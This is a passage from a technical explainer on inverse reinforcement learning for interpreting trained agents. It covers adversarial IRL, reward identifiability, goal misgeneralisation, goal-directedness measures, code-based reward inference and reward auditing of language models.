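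Ziebart and colleagues objected to another part of the 2007 method, which scores individual actions rather than whole routes. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, but two of them begin with the same road. Scoring by action gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of 50%, so the route that doesn't share its first road gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. An observer using that model would mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference. The problem doesn't arise for the delivery robot if its two routes separate at the first step and never branch again.

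### Separating the reward from progress towards it

The methods above struggle when the agent's surroundings are too complicated to model or when nobody has a good list of features. *Adversarial* IRL replaces both with neural networks and trial runs. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained an imitator alongside a second network, the *discriminator*, which estimates whether a step of behaviour came from the original agent or the imitator. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, its estimate is

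D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

where f is a score that the network learns and π(a | s) is the probability that the imitator would take that action.

In each training cycle, the imitator produces some runs and the discriminator learns to tell them from the original agent's. The discriminator's output then sets the imitator's reward, which is higher for steps that look like the original agent's. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and D is ½ everywhere. At that point f equals the logarithm of the original agent's action probabilities, so it describes the policy without explaining it.

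To get something more useful, Fu and colleagues split the score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The *reward term*, g, scores the state itself. The *shaping term*, γh(s′) − h(s), scores progress to a more promising state.

The delivery robot shows why g and h need separating. Suppose h rises by 1 for each cell nearer the door, and γ is 1. Along any complete route, the gains and losses in h add up to h at the door minus h at the start. This total is the same for both routes, so shaping cannot change which one is better. But it does make a step towards the door look good and a step away look bad, even if the step away is the start of the best detour. Someone who read only the combined scores might think the robot valued moving right, when it was only heading for a door on the right. The split is meant to leave mud and step penalties in g and put progress in h.

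Fu and colleagues proved that g recovers the true reward, apart from an unknown constant, if the outcome of each action is certain and the true reward depends only on the state. Because the constant is unknown, a state's score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other states.

They tested this on agents they trained themselves, hiding the training reward from the algorithm. In one test, an agent learned to reach a target in a maze by going round the left side of a wall. The researchers then moved the opening to the right and trained new agents on the inferred reward. These agents reached the target consistently only when g depended on the state alone. When the reward could also depend on the action, they tried to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

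In a harder test, the original agent was a simulated four-legged robot, and the researchers disabled two of its legs before training the new agent. With the state-only reward, the new agent learned to crawl and scored 130, while a copy of the original agent's policy scored −59 and failed to move forward. The inferred reward had therefore captured the goal of moving forward, but the new agent still scored less than half as much as an agent trained on the true reward, which scored 316.

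The conditions exclude many real agents. If the reward also depends on the action, a change in g can offset a change in h, so there is no single correct way to separate them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes one remedy, from research on people reading serial fiction. The researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero and estimated the reward for reading another chapter relative to that. Explaining a trained agent this way would require an action whose reward is already known.

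### Observing a trained policy instead of a person

Researchers developed much of IRL to learn from people, who supply limited data and can't repeat a decision under controlled conditions. But Ramachandran and Amir pointed out that the observed party could be an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent fits some of their assumptions better than a person does. They assume that the policy never changes, which is exactly true of a network that has finished training but not of a taxi driver, who learns new shortcuts and gets tired. The simulator in which the agent trained can also provide the environment model, whereas researchers studying a driver have to guess what the driver knew about the roads.

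Researchers can also run a trained policy as many times as they like. More runs help if the policy chooses at random or the runs begin in different places, but if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, every run from the same start will be identical. An algorithm that treats these copies as separate evidence will become too confident. If the delivery robot repeats the dry route ten times, the Bayesian calculation lowers the posterior for m = 3 to 0.22 and raises the posterior for m = 5 to 0.78, even though the last nine runs add no information if the robot can't vary its route.

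Choosing where the agent starts is more useful. Suppose researchers place the delivery robot where it can either cross one muddy cell or walk 4 extra steps to avoid it. If the robot plans perfectly, it will take the detour only if m is above 4. If it crosses the mud, m must be between 2 and 4, so m = 3 is the only one of the observer's three candidates that remains. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found a similar effect in its grid, where a single demonstration from the top right cell would have narrowed the possible rewards as much as seeing the agent's entire policy. But an agent may behave oddly from a starting position it never encountered in training.

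A trained network often gives a probability for each action, which an observer of a person can only estimate from repeated choices. If these probabilities follow the maximum-entropy model, then the logarithm of the ratio between two of them equals the difference between the actions' Q-values, multiplied by β. Suppose the network gives the first step of the dry route a probability of 88% and the first step of the muddy route 12%. The logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so

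β(2m − 4) = 2

This has many solutions if β is unknown. But suppose that at the new starting point the network gives the 4-step detour a probability of 27%. Then

β(m − 4) = −1

and the two equations together give m = 3 and β = 1. Two readings of the network replace the hundreds of runs that an observer would need to estimate the same probabilities.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on how well the model describes the agent's choices. Some training methods reward an agent for keeping its choices varied, which encourages probabilities of this form. Others can push the probability of the preferred action close to 100% even when that action is only slightly better, and the formula would then greatly exaggerate how much the agent would lose by choosing another action.

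Even if we know the probability of every action in every state, we can't identify the agent's reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit those probabilities, with one number left free for each state at each moment. If we make the simplest choice and set all those numbers to zero, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. That reward fits perfectly, but it explains only that the agent prefers whatever it usually does. A later section covers this ambiguity and the errors it causes.

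Trained policies also repeat their mistakes, whereas the maximum-entropy formula treats errors as random slips that average out over many runs. A network that mistakes a shadow for mud will make the same detour every time that shadow appears, and extra runs will only strengthen the evidence for the wrong penalty.

### Explaining a program that summarises news

The news summariser that Xie and colleagues set out to explain shows how adversarial IRL works on a trained agent. It condensed CNN and Daily Mail articles, choosing one word at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000. The researchers worked in three steps:

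1. They trained the summariser by reinforcement learning. Its reward came from ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person.
2. They trained a copy from scratch against a discriminator, using Fu and colleagues' method.
3. They averaged the discriminator's rewards for the original program's words over 36 parts of speech.

After possessive question words such as "whose", the highest averages were for possessive pronouns, superlative adverbs, determiners such as "the", and modal verbs such as "could". Singular and plural nouns came eighth and ninth out of 36 categories. Xie and colleagues concluded that the program prefers pronouns to nouns, but nouns also ranked high, and the only pronouns above them were possessive ones, not ordinary ones such as "she".

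They also measured how strongly each word's reward depended on three of its characteristics, on a scale where 0 means not at all. Word frequency scored 0.42, length in letters 0.24, and part of speech 0.20. The ranking that forms the main explanation uses part of speech, the characteristic most weakly connected to the reward. The measure has no direction, so the 0.42 score doesn't show whether the inferred reward favours common or rare words.

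The copy's low scores are a reason to doubt the inferred reward. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, the copy scored 14.21 and the original 42.80. On ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, the copy scored 8.23 and the original 19.12. If the inferred reward had captured what guided the original's choices, a program with the same structure, trained well on that reward, should have written similar summaries.

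Xie and colleagues regard the gap as normal for IRL. But when Fu and colleagues tested imitators in unchanged surroundings, the imitators scored much closer to the original agents. One scored 1,239 on the four-legged robot, against the original's 1,538, and another scored 1,840 on a simulated running robot, against 1,811. The comparison isn't exact, because choosing among 50,000 words is a harder problem, but it suggests that the method doesn't always lose two-thirds of the score.

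The low score could mean that the inferred reward is wrong, or that the copy failed to learn from a good one. Researchers could check by scoring both programs' summaries of the same articles with the finished reward function. If the copy's summaries scored as high as the original's, the reward would be missing something that made the original better. If they scored lower, the copy would not have learned to maximise the reward. Xie and colleagues report that the discriminator could tell the two programs' work apart by the end of training, which points to a problem with the copy, but they give no figures. They also don't report how an untrained copy scored, so it is unclear how much the copy learned.

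Even if the copy was at fault, the word rankings may not describe the original's goal. A discriminator can use any difference between the two programs' outputs to tell them apart. If the copy rarely used "whose", the word would reliably indicate the original and earn a high reward, whether or not it had helped the original score well in training. With a perfect copy, the discriminator's output would be the same for every word, leaving nothing to rank. The rankings could therefore partly reflect what the copy failed to learn.

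The summariser also does not meet the conditions under which adversarial IRL recovers the true reward, because its reward depends on its actions, which are the words it chooses. In this case the researchers knew the training reward, which was overlap with a human summary of the same article, and a ranking of parts of speech cannot express that goal. To infer that goal, the algorithm would have needed the human summaries, or at least a feature such as whether a word names something central to the article.

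## When an inferred reward misdescribes the agent

The copy of the news summariser scored so poorly that the failure was obvious. Other failures are harder to notice, because an inferred reward can reproduce everything an agent did and still mislead people about why the agent did it or what it will do elsewhere.

### Why many rewards fit one behaviour

Some changes to a reward function, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leave behaviour unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward also does, but only if runs never end or all last equally long. The delivery robot's runs differ in length, so adding 1 for every step would cancel the step cost, and the robot would then avoid mud no matter how small the penalty.

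*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng and others analysed in 1999, is a less obvious change. Take any function h that gives each state a number, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ with

R′ = R + γh(s′) − h(s)

The additions are the shaping term that Fu and colleagues tried to separate from the reward. Over an endless run from state s₀, with γ below 1, they sum to

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + [γ²h(s₂) − γh(s₁)] + [γ³h(s₃) − γ²h(s₂)] + …

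= −h(s₀)

because the first term in each bracket cancels the last term in the next. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out, this is true in every environment.

But a shaped reward can look very different from the original. Suppose the delivery robot's mud penalty is 3, γ is 1, and h is 3 in mud and 0 elsewhere. After shaping, stepping into mud from dry ground adds no penalty, moving from one muddy cell to the next adds a penalty of 3, and stepping out of the mud adds a penalty of 3. The muddy route still loses 6 points to mud, so the robot behaves as before. A supervisor who read the shaped reward would get the misleading impression that the robot can enter mud without penalty and is penalized for leaving it.

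Cao and colleagues also used a counting argument to show why one number per state remains undetermined even when an observer knows every action probability. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent facts about them, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. On a grid of 64 cells with 4 moves, 64 of the 256 numbers remain undetermined.

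Features that never vary cause a different problem. The robot earns the delivery bonus on both routes, so its choice of route doesn't show how much it would give up to complete a delivery, which a supervisor may badly want to know. If the robot could also decline the job and score 0, taking the dry route would show that the bonus is at least 8.

### What more environments and more agents can settle

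Cao and colleagues proved that a second set of observations can remove most of the ambiguity. If agents act optimally for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover the reward up to an added constant.

The delivery robot shows why a second discount factor helps. Suppose the mud penalty is 3 and the muddy cells are the second and third on the muddy route. With γ at 1, the robot takes the dry route whatever the bonus. With γ at 0.9, the bonus is worth more on the muddy route because it arrives four steps sooner, and the robot takes that route if the bonus is above about 11.5. An observer could therefore use the second robot's route to infer whether the bonus is above or below about 11.5.

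*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". The test combines the discount factors and transition probabilities of two environments with n states into one matrix. The observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, exactly when that matrix has 2n − 1 linearly independent columns. Restricting the reward to a few features makes recovery easier.

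They also found that no number of agents is enough to identify a reward that depends on something the agents cannot influence, such as the weather. If the delivery robot lost 5 points on every rainy day, it would lose them whichever route it took, so its behaviour would never reveal the loss.

These theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in each environment. A planner that receives a new map can work out new routes, but a trained network keeps the same policy and may perform badly in unfamiliar surroundings. Engineers could train a second network with a different discount factor, but it might not learn the same thing as the first.

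*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that the remaining ambiguity does no harm while people use the inferred reward in the environment where they inferred it, and proved that this guarantee disappears when the environment or discount factor changes. A supervisor who uses the inferred reward to predict what the robot would do in another building therefore has no such guarantee.

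### When mistakes look like preferences

An IRL algorithm needs a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. If that model is wrong, the error ends up in the inferred reward. Suppose the delivery robot has a γ of 0.9, a mud penalty of 3 and a bonus of 20, so it takes the muddy route. An analyst who assumes that γ is 1 will conclude that the penalty for a muddy cell is no larger than the penalty for two steps.

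Skalse and Abate proved that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount factor or the environment model can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference between two reward functions. At that distance, the two are almost unrelated. The result concerns the worst reward functions, and limiting the reward to a short list of sensible features may exclude many of those. Engineers still have good reason to record the discount factor they trained with, since it is often hard to work out afterwards.

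The agent may also have less information than the analyst assumes. If the delivery robot's map omits the muddy route, the robot will take the dry one because its map shows no other, and an algorithm that assumes a complete map will infer an aversion to mud.

Sometimes the analyst lacks information that the agent has. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how economists treat apparently random choices as responses to something the observer cannot see. If the delivery robot crosses mud on 12 runs out of 100, the maximum-entropy model treats those runs as slips. But the robot's sensors could have detected that the mud was frozen on those 12 runs, in which case the robot may never cross wet mud.

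Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and others in which a wrong model of the agent caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved.

### Whether behaviour can separate preferences from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that observation alone can never solve this problem. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a *planner*. An observer sees only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same one. All of these would account for the delivery robot's behaviour:

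- The reward penalises mud, and the planner picks the best route.
- The reward favours mud, and the planner picks the worst route.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the robot does and 0 for anything else, and the planner looks only one action ahead.
- The reward is always 0, and the planner produces this policy for any reward.

The combinations agree about every action in every state, so testing the robot in more places cannot separate them.

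Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest combination would not reliably identify a person's preferences. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The second combination is barely longer than the first, because it only reverses the sign of the reward and then reverses it back. The last two need little more than a description of the policy. A realistic account of a person would be longer, they argue, because it also has to separate the person's biases from their preferences. They conclude that observers need assumptions from outside the behaviour, such as people's shared judgements about when someone is acting irrationally. Their argument is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

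Critics reply that preferring simpler explanations may work better than this. The shortest description of a complicated policy might consist of a sensible planner and a sensible reward. If so, the odd combinations would be longer, because they would have to contain that description plus instructions for disguising it. But the difference might be only a few symbols, which would be weak evidence for choosing between opposite goals.

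A stronger reply is available for trained agents, because engineers know how the planner was produced. Training favours actions that earn more reward, so it would not have produced a network that reliably chose the worst actions. This is the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, but it supports conclusions only about situations that occurred in training.

The distinction matters most when someone changes the agent. If engineers gave the delivery robot a better planner, it would get better at avoiding mud if its reward penalised mud, but would seek mud out if its reward favoured it.

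### Goals that matched the reward only in training

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent stays competent in new surroundings but pursues a goal other than the one its engineers rewarded. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, always with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it. An observer of the training levels could not have told whether the agent was trying to get the coin or go right.

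The end of each level also had a wall, so the agent might have been trying to reach the wall. The researchers made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right" as the goal. But the agent's *critic*, a component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An explanation based on those estimates would have given a different goal from one based on the agent's actions.

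In another test, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward could not have determined which it would choose, because the target in training had always been both yellow and a line.

Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere in it.

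A success rate can overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal, because the agent may succeed by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a comparison agent that could not see the coin still ran into it in 55.50% of levels.

Later work has tried to prevent or predict misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied training that concentrates on the environments where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, an agent that minimises its largest shortfall cannot misgeneralise in this way. In grid worlds, current versions of the method were more robust than standard training but did not always produce such an agent.

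Brown and Young tested whether an agent's training history could predict its later preferences. They trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, then retrained some of them with a different object. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Retrained agents also kept preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. A model with 57 adjustable settings, shared across 298 agents, predicted these preferences well, and a version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also worked for those trained in two. An agent's most recent training reward may therefore not fully describe its goals.

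### When "goal" is a fair description

On Dennett's view, we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). They take a candidate reward, use the maximum-entropy model to predict the agent's actions, and measure how far the predictions beat random guessing:

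MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log P(action) − log(1/k)]

P(action) is the probability the model assigns to the action the agent took, k is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all decisions in a run. The formula uses the β that predicts best.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is 0.19. If it always does, MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If it moves at random, MEG is 0.

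A high MEG score does not identify the agent's goal. If the delivery robot chooses the dry route on 88 runs out of 100, and we treat the route as a single decision, its MEG is 0.33 for any mud penalty other than 2, because β adjusts to fit the robot's choices. MacDermott and colleagues also allow β to be negative, so a reward for crossing mud gets the same score. The measure shows that the robot's choices depend on the difference between the routes, but not how much mud matters or even whether it is penalized or rewarded.

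The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four in a grid world with a cliff, an optimal agent's score fell because more policies would have reached the target by accident. If the candidate goal can be the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the maximum score, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's third combination.

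Langosco and colleagues used a related test to distinguish a wrong goal from no goal. They compared how likely a run was if the agent was seeking some goal with how likely it was if the agent was following an arbitrary fixed rule. The probability of being goal-seeking was above 99.9% for a policy that went to the target's old location, and about 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also uses a ratio, comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one more goal-directed than the other.

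An agent can also fail because it lacks the ability to succeed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's score with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

An agent that does its best scores 1 even if it performs poorly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by also looking inside the network for signs of what it represents about its surroundings and its next moves.

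*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behavioural nor internal measures of goal-directedness can be objective. Behavioural measures depend on prior definitions of goals and agents, and internal measures depend on how researchers interpret the network's states. This is easier to accept for people who only need to predict an agent than for people who want to know what it "really" wants. The first group can ask whether "it is heading for the door" predicts a robot's movements better than a rival description such as "it follows the left-hand wall".

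### Checking an inferred reward

Engineers can train a new agent on the inferred reward and compare it with the original, use the reward to predict what the original will do in new environments, or report a probability distribution over rewards. The checks catch different failures:

| Failure | Retraining | New environments | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | Yes, unless a listed feature stands in for it | Yes, if the two features separate | No |
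| Misleading shaping | No | No | Yes, if it includes the other versions |
| Feature that never varied | No | Yes, if it varies there | Yes |
| Mistake read as a preference | Often not | Yes, if the cause of the mistake changes | Only if it allows for such mistakes |
| Goal that matched only in training | No | Yes, if the goals separate | Yes, if both are candidates |

As with the news summariser, a poor match after retraining could be due to either the inferred reward or the retraining. A good match can also be misleading. Suppose someone wrongly inferred that the CoinRun agent's goal was to collect coins, and trained a new agent on that reward in the original levels. The new agent would probably learn to go right, as the first one did, and so would also run past relocated coins. The two agents would match even though the inferred goal was wrong. A better test is to calculate the best behaviour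 under the inferred reward in the level with relocated coins, and compare the original agent's behaviour with it.

New environments are most informative when the candidate goals predict different behaviour there, as they did at the passable wall. The result should also be compared with a baseline, such as the agent that could not see the coin. Brown and Young scored each object using three-quarters of an agent's choices between pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% by chance. All the test mazes were of the same general kind, so this does not show that the scores would hold in a different kind of task.

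A distribution over candidate goals can mislead when the list of candidates is incomplete. If "go right" is missing from the list, more runs through the original CoinRun levels can make "get the coin" look almost certain. Analysts can add rival goals, discount factors and kinds of mistake, but each addition multiplies the number of combinations to compare. Langosco and colleagues calculated such probabilities in a small grid world, where the possible goals were its squares, and warned that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

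## Making an inferred reward readable: code, named features and contrasting examples

An inferred reward can pass all of these checks and still be a neural network, which is no easier to read than the policy it should explain. Researchers have tried to make such rewards readable by writing them as programs, splitting them into named parts, and showing pairs of runs that earn different scores.

### From decision trees to programs

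Some early attempts used a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a score. For the delivery robot, a tree could ask whether a cell is muddy, then whether the parcel is fragile, and subtract 3 points only if both answers are yes. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) describes work that learned rewards as trees from the start, and work by Russel and Santos that trained a tree to copy a finished reward network. Anyone who can follow a flow chart can read a small tree. But a tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endings, and a smaller one may be too simple to fit the agent's behaviour.

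A program can express the same conditions and can also count, measure distances and reuse its own parts. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a project at Apple, used a language model to write reward functions in the programming language Python. Their method has three steps:

1. The language model reads some demonstrations by an expert and writes a set of candidate functions. Each function takes a state and returns a score.
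2. An evolutionary search improves the candidates. It rates each one with the discriminator formula from adversarial IRL, which favours code that scores the expert's states high and other states low. The language model then rewrites the better candidates after seeing their code and some states they scored wrongly. The search keeps the best versions and repeats this for up to 100 rounds.
3. A new agent trains on the best function. The states it visits join the examples that should score low, and the search resumes.

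The third step can expose loopholes. Suppose a candidate gave the delivery robot a point for every moment it spent beside the door. A new agent would learn to wait there without delivering anything, and the next version of the code would have to score those states lower. Sapora and colleagues used this step only for simulated robots, repeating it ten times. In their other tests, they judged the original examples to be enough.

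### How well the generated code worked

The simulated robots came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to walk or hop. The researchers trained new agents on the generated code and scored them with the true reward. They tried two language models as the programmer, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder:

| Robot | Trained on the true reward | Code by GPT-4o | Code by Qwen3-Coder | Adversarial IRL |
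|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,512 |

The code did better than adversarial IRL on Hopper and Ant, about as well on Walker, and worse on Humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect the language models struggled with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's body. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

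In BabyAI, an agent moves around small rooms and follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The search used at most eight expert runs per level, and on all 20 levels it found code that scored every expert state above every other state. In a test that combined tasks, an agent trained on the code succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward. GAIL, an older imitation method, used 2,000 expert runs per task and reached 31%. On one level, training on the code led to 100% success, compared with 39% for the true reward. The code can make learning easier by giving points for progress, whereas the true reward comes only when the agent succeeds.

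Code that separates the examples perfectly may still miss the goal. Sapora and colleagues invented three levels that the language model could not have seen. In one, the agent had to open the door that matched a key, and it succeeded 35% of the time with the code and 79% with the true reward. In another, it had to move a red ball and a blue ball into opposite rooms. The code sometimes checked that the agent had picked up and dropped both balls but ignored where it dropped them. On a level with two doors, the code often ignored the order in which the agent should open them.

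One extra counterexample easily fixes such errors, according to Sapora and colleagues, but someone has to notice them first. A programmer could do that by reading the function and seeing that the rooms appear nowhere in it. With a reward network, they would have to think of a test that exposes the error.

The third set of tests used the clock app on Android phones. The 28 demonstrations came from people setting a timer or using the stopwatch. Most of the contrasting examples came from other apps, such as the calculator, so code that only recognised the clock app would separate many of them from the demonstrations. This makes perfect separation less impressive. The researchers then trained agents on the code in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. They published the success rate as a curve averaged over three tasks, which doesn't show how well the agents did on each task.

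### What readers can find in the code

The timer function gives 0.2 points for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing the right digits in the right order, and 100 when the display matches the requested time. A programmer reading the code can see at once that the goal is to set the exact time and that the smaller amounts reward progress towards it. They can also see that the agent gets the 100 points whether or not it starts the timer.

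Reading the code also reveals errors that the demonstrations did not. The function searches the user's request for digits and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none. If a user asked for a timer of "half an hour", the function would reward the agent for setting a one-minute timer.

The function for the hopping robot is much less helpful. It adds and subtracts multiples of "feature 0", "feature 5" and so on, with no labels to show which part of the robot's body each one describes. A programmer can follow the arithmetic but would have to look up what the features refer to.

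One of the code's comments (notes in ordinary English that the computer ignores) is also wrong. It describes a strong bonus for negative values of feature 0, but a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2 points, and a later line subtracts another half point. Positive values lower the reward too, so the code favours values near zero. A reader who couldn't program would have to rely on the comment and would be misled.

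Sapora and colleagues did not test whether programmers or non-programmers could understand the code. They also did not try the method on an agent that had learned the wrong goal, where an explanation would matter most. They credit the language model's prior knowledge for the small number of demonstrations it needed, but that knowledge could be a disadvantage with such an agent. Given the CoinRun agent's training runs, a language model might well write a reward for collecting coins, because video games usually reward that, even though the agent had learned to go right.

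### Explaining a reward by contrast

People may be able to learn what a reward function favours from examples instead of reading the function itself. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes showing them two short runs that begin in the same state and then diverge, each with its average reward per step. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight scores +4 and one that swerves scores +2. The first score would mean little by itself, but comparing it with the second suggests that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the next lane, although a single pair can't show which.

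Suppose the delivery robot's mud penalty is 3 and the muddy cells are the second and third on the muddy route. The first three steps of that route score −1, −4 and −4, an average of −3, while the first three steps of the dry route average −1. A viewer who sees both films and both averages can work out that the two muddy cells lower the total score by 6 points.

The same pair can mislead someone who wants to predict the robot's route. If the mud penalty were 1, the robot would take the muddy route, because it is four steps shorter overall. But the dry route would still look better in the pair, with an average of −1 against about −1.7, because the pair ends before the difference in length matters. Short pairs explain how the reward function scores each step, but the viewer still has to work out what the agent will plan. In one of Wehner's tests, the runs chosen by the best search method averaged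 fewer than three steps.

An algorithm can generate far more pairs than anyone would watch, so Wehner and colleagues rank them by a weighted sum of six criteria:

- The two runs differ greatly in reward.
- They are otherwise similar.
- The pair adds something to those already shown.
- It begins where the agent strongly prefers some actions over others.
- The alternative run is one that the agent might plausibly have taken.
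- Both runs are short.

The main search method starts from each state in a run, tries many continuations, and explores the promising ones further. A simpler method makes the agent deviate for three steps and then lets it carry on as usual.

Wehner tested the pairs in a simulated burning building on a 6-by-6 grid. The true reward gave 10 points for each person rescued and 1 point for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. An adversarial IRL algorithm inferred a reward network from 1,000 runs by a trained agent, and each search method then produced 1,000 pairs to explain that network.

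Another neural network stood in for the person learning from these explanations. It was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 features such as the distance to the nearest person, and then predicted rewards for pairs it had not seen. When the new pairs came from the same search method, its predictions correlated at 0.95 or higher with the reward network's scores. On a mixture of pairs from all the methods, the correlation fell to about 0.6 for a learner trained on pairs from the main search method and to just over 0.5 for one trained on pairs from the simpler method. For a learner trained on random pairs, the correlation was 0.31 when it predicted the reward of a single run and 0.15 when it predicted the difference between two.

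Choosing the pairs carefully helped, but a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about a third of the variation in rewards. So the learner had missed much of what the reward network rewarded, even after 800 examples, which is probably far more than a person would have the patience to study.

People might also need different pairs from those that helped the network. Choosing pairs with a large difference in reward worked best for it, while favouring short runs made little difference or was slightly harmful. Wehner warns that length may still matter to people, because they can keep only a few features in mind at once. Psychologists have found that people readily reason about what would have happened otherwise, and almost anyone could watch two films of a burning building. But no people took part in the test, so we don't know whether viewers would draw the right conclusion about the reward.

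### Inferring what training changed in a language model

Language models are a further difficulty because they have no map with muddy cells to provide the features. Researchers usually give a model the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning, then look for a reward that favours the answers given after training. For features, they often use *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a network.

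Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two small language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to write less toxic text. The reward they inferred for each was a weighted sum of embeddings, chosen to score non-toxic answers above toxic ones, with a heavier penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round. These rewards classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. However, in a breakdown of the smaller model's results, the reward caught only half of the toxic sentences and passed 99% of the others, which would be about 75% accuracy, not 84%, on their evenly balanced test set.

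Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the inferred rewards. The smaller model's chance of producing toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, about as much as with the original reward. For the larger model, the original reward only reduced it from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the similar result with the inferred reward, 22.3%, is weak evidence that the inferred reward works as well.

They describe each weight as applying to a feature with a clear meaning for people. This would be true of a feature such as "contains a slur", but the individual numbers in an embedding have no such meaning. Someone could still learn about the reward by editing a sentence and comparing the scores, much as with Wehner's pairs. When the researchers deleted an insult from the end of a complaint, the larger model's inferred reward rose from −8.7 to −2.3, but the smaller model's only moved from 1.37 to 1.39. An auditor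 would learn from the second result that the smaller model's inferred reward misses some insults.

The inference also produced many different rewards that worked about equally well. Eight versions from a single training run classified text well, but some gave large bonuses to harmless sentences and others gave large penalties to toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, because developers can choose the reward that suits their purpose. That helps someone training a new model, but it is a drawback for someone explaining an existing one, because the explanation depends on which version they pick.

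Bou and colleagues address this in their Alignment Auditor by estimating a probability distribution over the weights. They begin with a prior in which every weight is probably near zero. To update it, they use the same kind of formula that gave the delivery robot's chance of taking the dry route. Here, the trained model's answer is more likely to be preferred the more it outscores the earlier model's. Calculating the updated distribution exactly is impractical, so they approximate it with a bell curve for each weight. They process the answers in five batches, using the result from each batch as the prior for the next.

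The distribution narrowed with each batch. When the researchers trained a model on the average reward after the first batch, it learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-answer. Models trained on the later rewards wrote fluently, and their toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the known reward. An auditor who stopped after the first batch would therefore have described the original goal badly.

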